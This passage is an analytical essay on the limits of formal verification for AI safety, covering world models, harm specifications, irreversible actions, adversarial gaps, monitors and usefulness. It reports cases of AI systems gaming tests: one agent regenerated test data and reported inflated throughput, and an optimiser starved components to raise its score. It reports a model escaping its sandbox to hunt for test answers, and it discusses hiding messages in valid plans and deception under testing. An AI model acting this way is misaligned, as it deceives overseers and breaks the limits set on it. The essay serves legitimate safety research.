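The stopping car shows how quickly this happens. Obstacles at walking pace added only 6 m to the distance it needs at 20 m/s. If the obstacle could be another car approaching at 30 m/s, the same formula gives a total of 167 m. Even from a standstill, the car could move off only if every other vehicle was at least 20.3 m away, so in traffic it would hardly move. The highway proof avoids this problem by modelling a single lane, so it doesn't cover a driver who crosses into that lane from the other side of the road.

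Seshia and colleagues recommend using probabilities where the data support them and conservative limits elsewhere. They expect that parts of these models, especially those about human behaviour, will have to be learned from data, because hand-written models don't capture how much people vary.

A learned model can predict well without supporting any guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat. The robot played well, but nobody had proved a limit on how far the springs' behavior could differ from the rubber's. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, since errors can enter at other stages, such as planning or memory, and persist when the model is updated.

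Some researchers are trying to attach such limits to learned models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn both a predictive model and a simpler one that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the simplification's error. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) favours a model with a modest certified range and a reliable way to refuse questions outside it over a more accurate one with no known limits.

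Both ideas resemble a domain constraint with a monitor, which hybrid-systems researchers have made work for cars and water tanks. However, a model's measured error describes only the situations in which it was measured, and an AI system that uses the model to search for unusual plans will tend to end up in other situations.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model still has to convince everybody that the model matches the world closely enough. He thinks this leaves the problem unsolved and has only "moved it around a bit". He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

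Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantee relative to a world model, so they can't dispute that the problem moves to that model. They argue that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit.

Past proofs give them some support. Proof work produced the stopping car's 13.7 m margin for reaction time and exposed the timing fault in ACAS X. A list of threats might have included "the system reacts too late", but not the 13.7 m margin.

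In both cases, though, the researchers started with equations they had good reason to believe. If the equations for a social system are guesses, a proof based on them is only as reliable as those guesses, and Hatfield-Dodds is probably right that the time is better spent on threats. A proof can still help find contradictions. Ammann suggests something like this for models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, where she expects the goal may have to shift from correctness to consistency.

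### A formula for harm

Two engineers with the same measurements will agree on whether a collision happened, because a collision is a condition on positions, but no such condition exists for harm. Ammann would let specifications compare the system with doing nothing, for example by limiting how much the system may add to the probability of a bad outcome. If 3 per cent of patients would have a complication anyway and 4 per cent have one when an AI system plans their treatment, the system has added one percentage point. This separates the system's effect from bad luck, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes count as harm and estimate what would have happened without the system.

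The same difficulty arises in software. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, one programmer pointed out that it is much easier to prove that a program never overflows its own memory than to prove that it won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server by sending a series of ordinary requests. The second proof would need a description of every system on the internet that the program might contact, including the bugs that nobody has found.

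People also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. The agent detected that the test data were predictable and made the program regenerate them instead of storing them. The program passed every correctness test, and the agent reported about six times the original throughput. The requirements didn't state that the program had to store users' data. People discover other requirements only when they see the system at work. For example, they may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out a few thousand dollars.

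Supporters reply that they only need to describe the states that a particular system must avoid in a particular setting, not write a formula for everything people value. This worked for the ground robots, where passive safety replaced the impossible requirement "never collide".

Seshia and colleagues similarly recommend deriving requirements on learned components, such as the car's camera, from the requirement on the whole car. At 20 m/s, for example, the stopping car's camera must not miss an obstacle within the 47.0 m that the guard requires. Engineers then know what to test, but they can't prove a theorem about the camera, because no formula over pixels defines "obstacle". The safety case therefore treats the camera's performance as an assumption with a measured failure rate.

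Even this narrower kind of specification seems out of reach for conversation. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a chatbot's specification can't simply require true statements. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely concede the point in their published reply to critics, where they say the approach isn't promising for chatbots and suggest electrical grids and supply chains instead.

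### When nothing works like a brake

Every monitored car in the earlier sections could slow down or stop when something went wrong. But an AI system can do things that no later command will undo. It could publish a dangerous design, or copy itself to a computer that the system's owners don't control, where the copy would remain after they switched off the original.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose checking recoverability instead of safety. An advanced controller runs the system, and before each step a verifier checks that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety after that step. The verifier needs to check only about two steps ahead, however long the system runs. The stopping car's invariant and guard already work this way.

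For an irreversible action, the equivalent of the stopping distance is infinite. The guard then has to forbid the action outright, or somebody has to accept the risk in advance. Forbidding it is practical when the action is easy to recognise, such as opening a network connection to an unapproved address, but not when it looks like ordinary work. For example, an answer to a chemistry question may be harmless in one reader's hands and dangerous in another's, and nobody can take it back once it has been read.

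Useful proofs are possible even for aircraft, which can't brake to a stop in flight. Jeannin and colleagues could prove which ACAS X advisories were safe because they had a formula for when it becomes too late to avoid a collision. If an AI system gradually gains influence over a company's decisions, people might not agree on when it became too late to intervene, even in hindsight.

### An opponent that looks for the weak assumption

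The bound in the previous section gives each assumption a probability of failing. For brakes or weather, engineers can estimate that probability from past records, and the weather does not depend on what a proof assumes. That estimate means little if an attacker chooses the conditions. If brake tests cover only dry roads and 1 per cent of trips take place on ice, an attacker who can pick the trip will pick an icy one.

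AI systems can find such gaps without intending harm. In July 2026, according to Krentsel and colleagues, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw in the software that separated it from the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. In a separate case, Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations in three of 141,006 test runs because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. The models treated these systems as part of the exercise.

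The people who ran both sets of tests had assumed the test environment was isolated. Moon and Varshney's theorem about the software around an agent depends on much the same assumption, that every effect passes through the verified boundary. If an agent got around the boundary, their proof would still be correct but would no longer protect anybody.

Omohundro draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He thinks powerful AI makes proofs more urgent, because complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. He also answers the common objection that no algorithm can verify every program by saying that engineers can design their systems so that proofs are possible.

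He is right about flaws inside the model, where hybrid-systems proofs already assume the worst case. The theorem about the stopping car covers every obstacle that obeys the model's speed limit, including one that is trying to cause a crash, and Cleaveland and colleagues' theorems cover a hostile pilot. But these opponents can only take actions that the model contains, which don't include jamming the sensors.

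Some supporters of formal methods therefore claim much less than Omohundro does. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* treats proof as one layer of defence among several. A proof can remove the gap between a program and its specification, but attackers can still exploit the gap between the specification and the world. They can also exploit side channels, which leak information in ways the specification ignores, such as through computation time. According to the essay, a sufficiently powerful AI could probably escape even from a formally verified container, and specifications for human values, or even for mechanical engineering, probably would not survive an AI searching hard for loopholes. The essay describes Omohundro as preferring to close the gap between specification and world rather than rely on several layers.

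The evidence supports using proof as one layer of protection among several. VeriPhy's small robot had proofs down to machine code, but it still depended on a sensor margin that none of them checked. Removing some weaknesses is still useful even if others remain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that proving only the properties people can define would substantially reduce the ways an agent could exploit a system.

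An AI system might also hide a message in work that passes every check. If 1,024 plans all satisfy the specification, the choice between them can carry 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Supporters suggest requiring a second proof that the solution is the only one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, and that choice carries one bit per question. This could work for a question such as which schedule costs least, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An essay or a software design has no single right answer, so people would have to accept a looser limit on the system's freedom.

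The strongest doubts concern a system that behaves well because it has recognised a test. *When is misalignment just a bug* was written by someone who helped develop a standard method for verifying computer chips and has spent a decade on self-driving cars. The author is fairly confident that such tools can help with many kinds of misaligned behaviour, but much less confident about strategic deception.

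### What a monitor can't measure

A system with a guarantee still needs a runtime monitor to detect when the guarantee doesn't apply. In the waypoint study, the theorem didn't apply to most of the drive on the clover course, and nobody would have known this without a monitor.

The monitor could detect this because position, speed and time are easy to measure. Many effects of AI systems have no such measurement. A company can count how often users follow a chatbot's advice, but that doesn't show whether the chatbot persuaded them with good reasons or manipulated them. Other effects can be measured only when it is too late to act, such as the loss of skills in a profession that has relied on AI for ten years.

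Seshia and colleagues propose a partial remedy: use software to derive the assumptions about the surroundings that a guarantee depends on, and prefer assumptions that the available sensors can check. ModelPlex does something close to this for hybrid systems. The remedy helps when several sets of assumptions would support the same proof and one of them is easy to measure. But Seshia and colleagues also point out that for many AI systems, nobody knows all the relevant variables, so some can't be included in the assumptions.

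Dickson raises another measurement problem, which is how to tell whether the system in front of you is the one the proof covers. A DNA machine might contain a faulty or altered circuit, and the user of an online chatbot has no access to the machine running it. Supporters reply that cryptography can tie a proof to particular software, and that tamper-resistant hardware could confirm what is running.

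For software, the main difficulty in checking that a proof concerns the right system is the effort involved. Anyone with the file can compute a short fingerprint and compare it with the one in the proof. Somebody has to inspect a physical machine, and then trust that nothing has changed since. Ammann lists this problem among her programme's open challenges, because a regulator can't act on a proof without good reason to think it concerns the right system.

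### Safe but useless

A car that never moves satisfies every collision theorem in the earlier sections. Optimisers find the same kind of shortcut. Krentsel and colleagues mention one that had to balance the load across a model's specialised parts and improved its score by sending some of them no work. People who want a useful system have to specify usefulness as well as safety, and then prove it or test for it.

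A recent theorem suggests that usefulness is harder to certify than safety. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a hypothetical gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides whether it may run, accepting only evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

- **"Never open the safe."** If a program breaks this rule, a record of the run up to that moment proves it. No system of evidence can confirm every program that obeys the rule, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may open the safe at the next one.
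- **"Answer every customer eventually."** For this rule, no system can confirm every program that obeys or every program that doesn't. A customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow, and a customer who has an answer proves nothing about the next one.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists, so anyone who could certify that the program never opens the safe would have proved the conjecture.

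Practical engineers can easily answer such examples by rejecting the program. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* uses the same conjecture and remarks that code whose behaviour depended on it would never pass an ordinary review. Pérez-Acle largely agrees. His gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. It may reject everything else, so it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare, and he describes the obstacle as adversarial rather than typical.

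A deadline also makes the second rule much easier to check. "Answer every customer within ten seconds" fails at a definite moment, so a violation leaves a record. With a fixed time limit, a computer can in principle decide every case, although for some programs any reliable checker takes about as long as running the program to the limit.

The waypoint study is consistent with this, since its liveness proof took more work than its safety proof. It also had a clear definition of success: reaching the waypoint. For an AI research assistant or tutor, people would first have to agree on what counts as a useful answer.

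Hatfield-Dodds doubts that provable systems would be useful enough to compete. He broadly favours having AI write verified software, but he expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at the tasks it does best, so the risks of machine-learning systems would remain. He also does not think that restricting AI to the role of a tool would last, because somebody will turn the tool into an agent by asking it which action to take next, connecting the answer to a robot and running the whole thing in a loop.

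Omohundro replies that people can keep machine learning and place a gatekeeper between the AI and the world that allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof. This works for a car with a control envelope. In the customer-service experiments, however, the strict policy reduced the agents' successes on legitimate tasks by about three-quarters. Few companies would accept that loss voluntarily, so the reply also depends on laws requiring gatekeepers.

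### Which obstacles can better AI lower?

Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving but not with modelling, at least until AI systems were far more capable than human experts, which he thought would be too late. Supporters expected help with both. They wanted AI assistants to draft models for people to check, search the scientific literature for competing theories, and produce surprising cases that expose a bad specification.

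Later events have supported what both sides expected about proofs, but there is less evidence about modelling. Language models can turn textbook physics problems into formal models fairly often, and they have found many errors in specifications that experts wrote, but both tasks have a known answer or a second version to compare with. The table separates the work that should become easier from the work that needs a decision or a measurement.

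| | Better AI may lower the cost | Somebody still has to define or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writing equations where the science is known | How people and institutions will respond |
| Specification | Turning an agreed rule into logic and finding contradictions | Which outcomes count as harm |
| Fallback | Designing a backup and proving that it can recover the system | When an effect can no longer be undone |
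| Opponent | Removing flaws from software and checking more kinds of attack | Whether an attack exists outside the model |
| Monitor | Deriving checks and running them quickly | Effects that have no sensor or that appear years later |
| Usefulness | Proving that a system reaches a stated goal | What a useful result is |

Hatfield-Dodds notes that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers don't apply to the network that actually runs. Accounting for rounding adds to the work a proof takes. VeriPhy's developers did it for a small monitor by using interval arithmetic. Doing the same for a large language model is far beyond current verifiers, but it is clear what such a proof would have to show.

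Adding more AI reviewers won't by itself fill in the right-hand column. Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who work from the same requirements and the same model can all miss the same omission. New information has to come from people who know what they want, or from the world. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) divides the work in the same way, with the verifier checking the answer and people checking the question.

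A problem can move from one column to the other, as it did when researchers worked out definitions of safety that could be proved for a robot in a crowd. Safeguarded AI has moved towards problems where people have already worked out such definitions. In late 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Engineers can write down which data a firewall should let through. An AI system could suggest similar definitions for medical advice or persuasion, and work out what each would permit, but the people affected would still have to agree on one.
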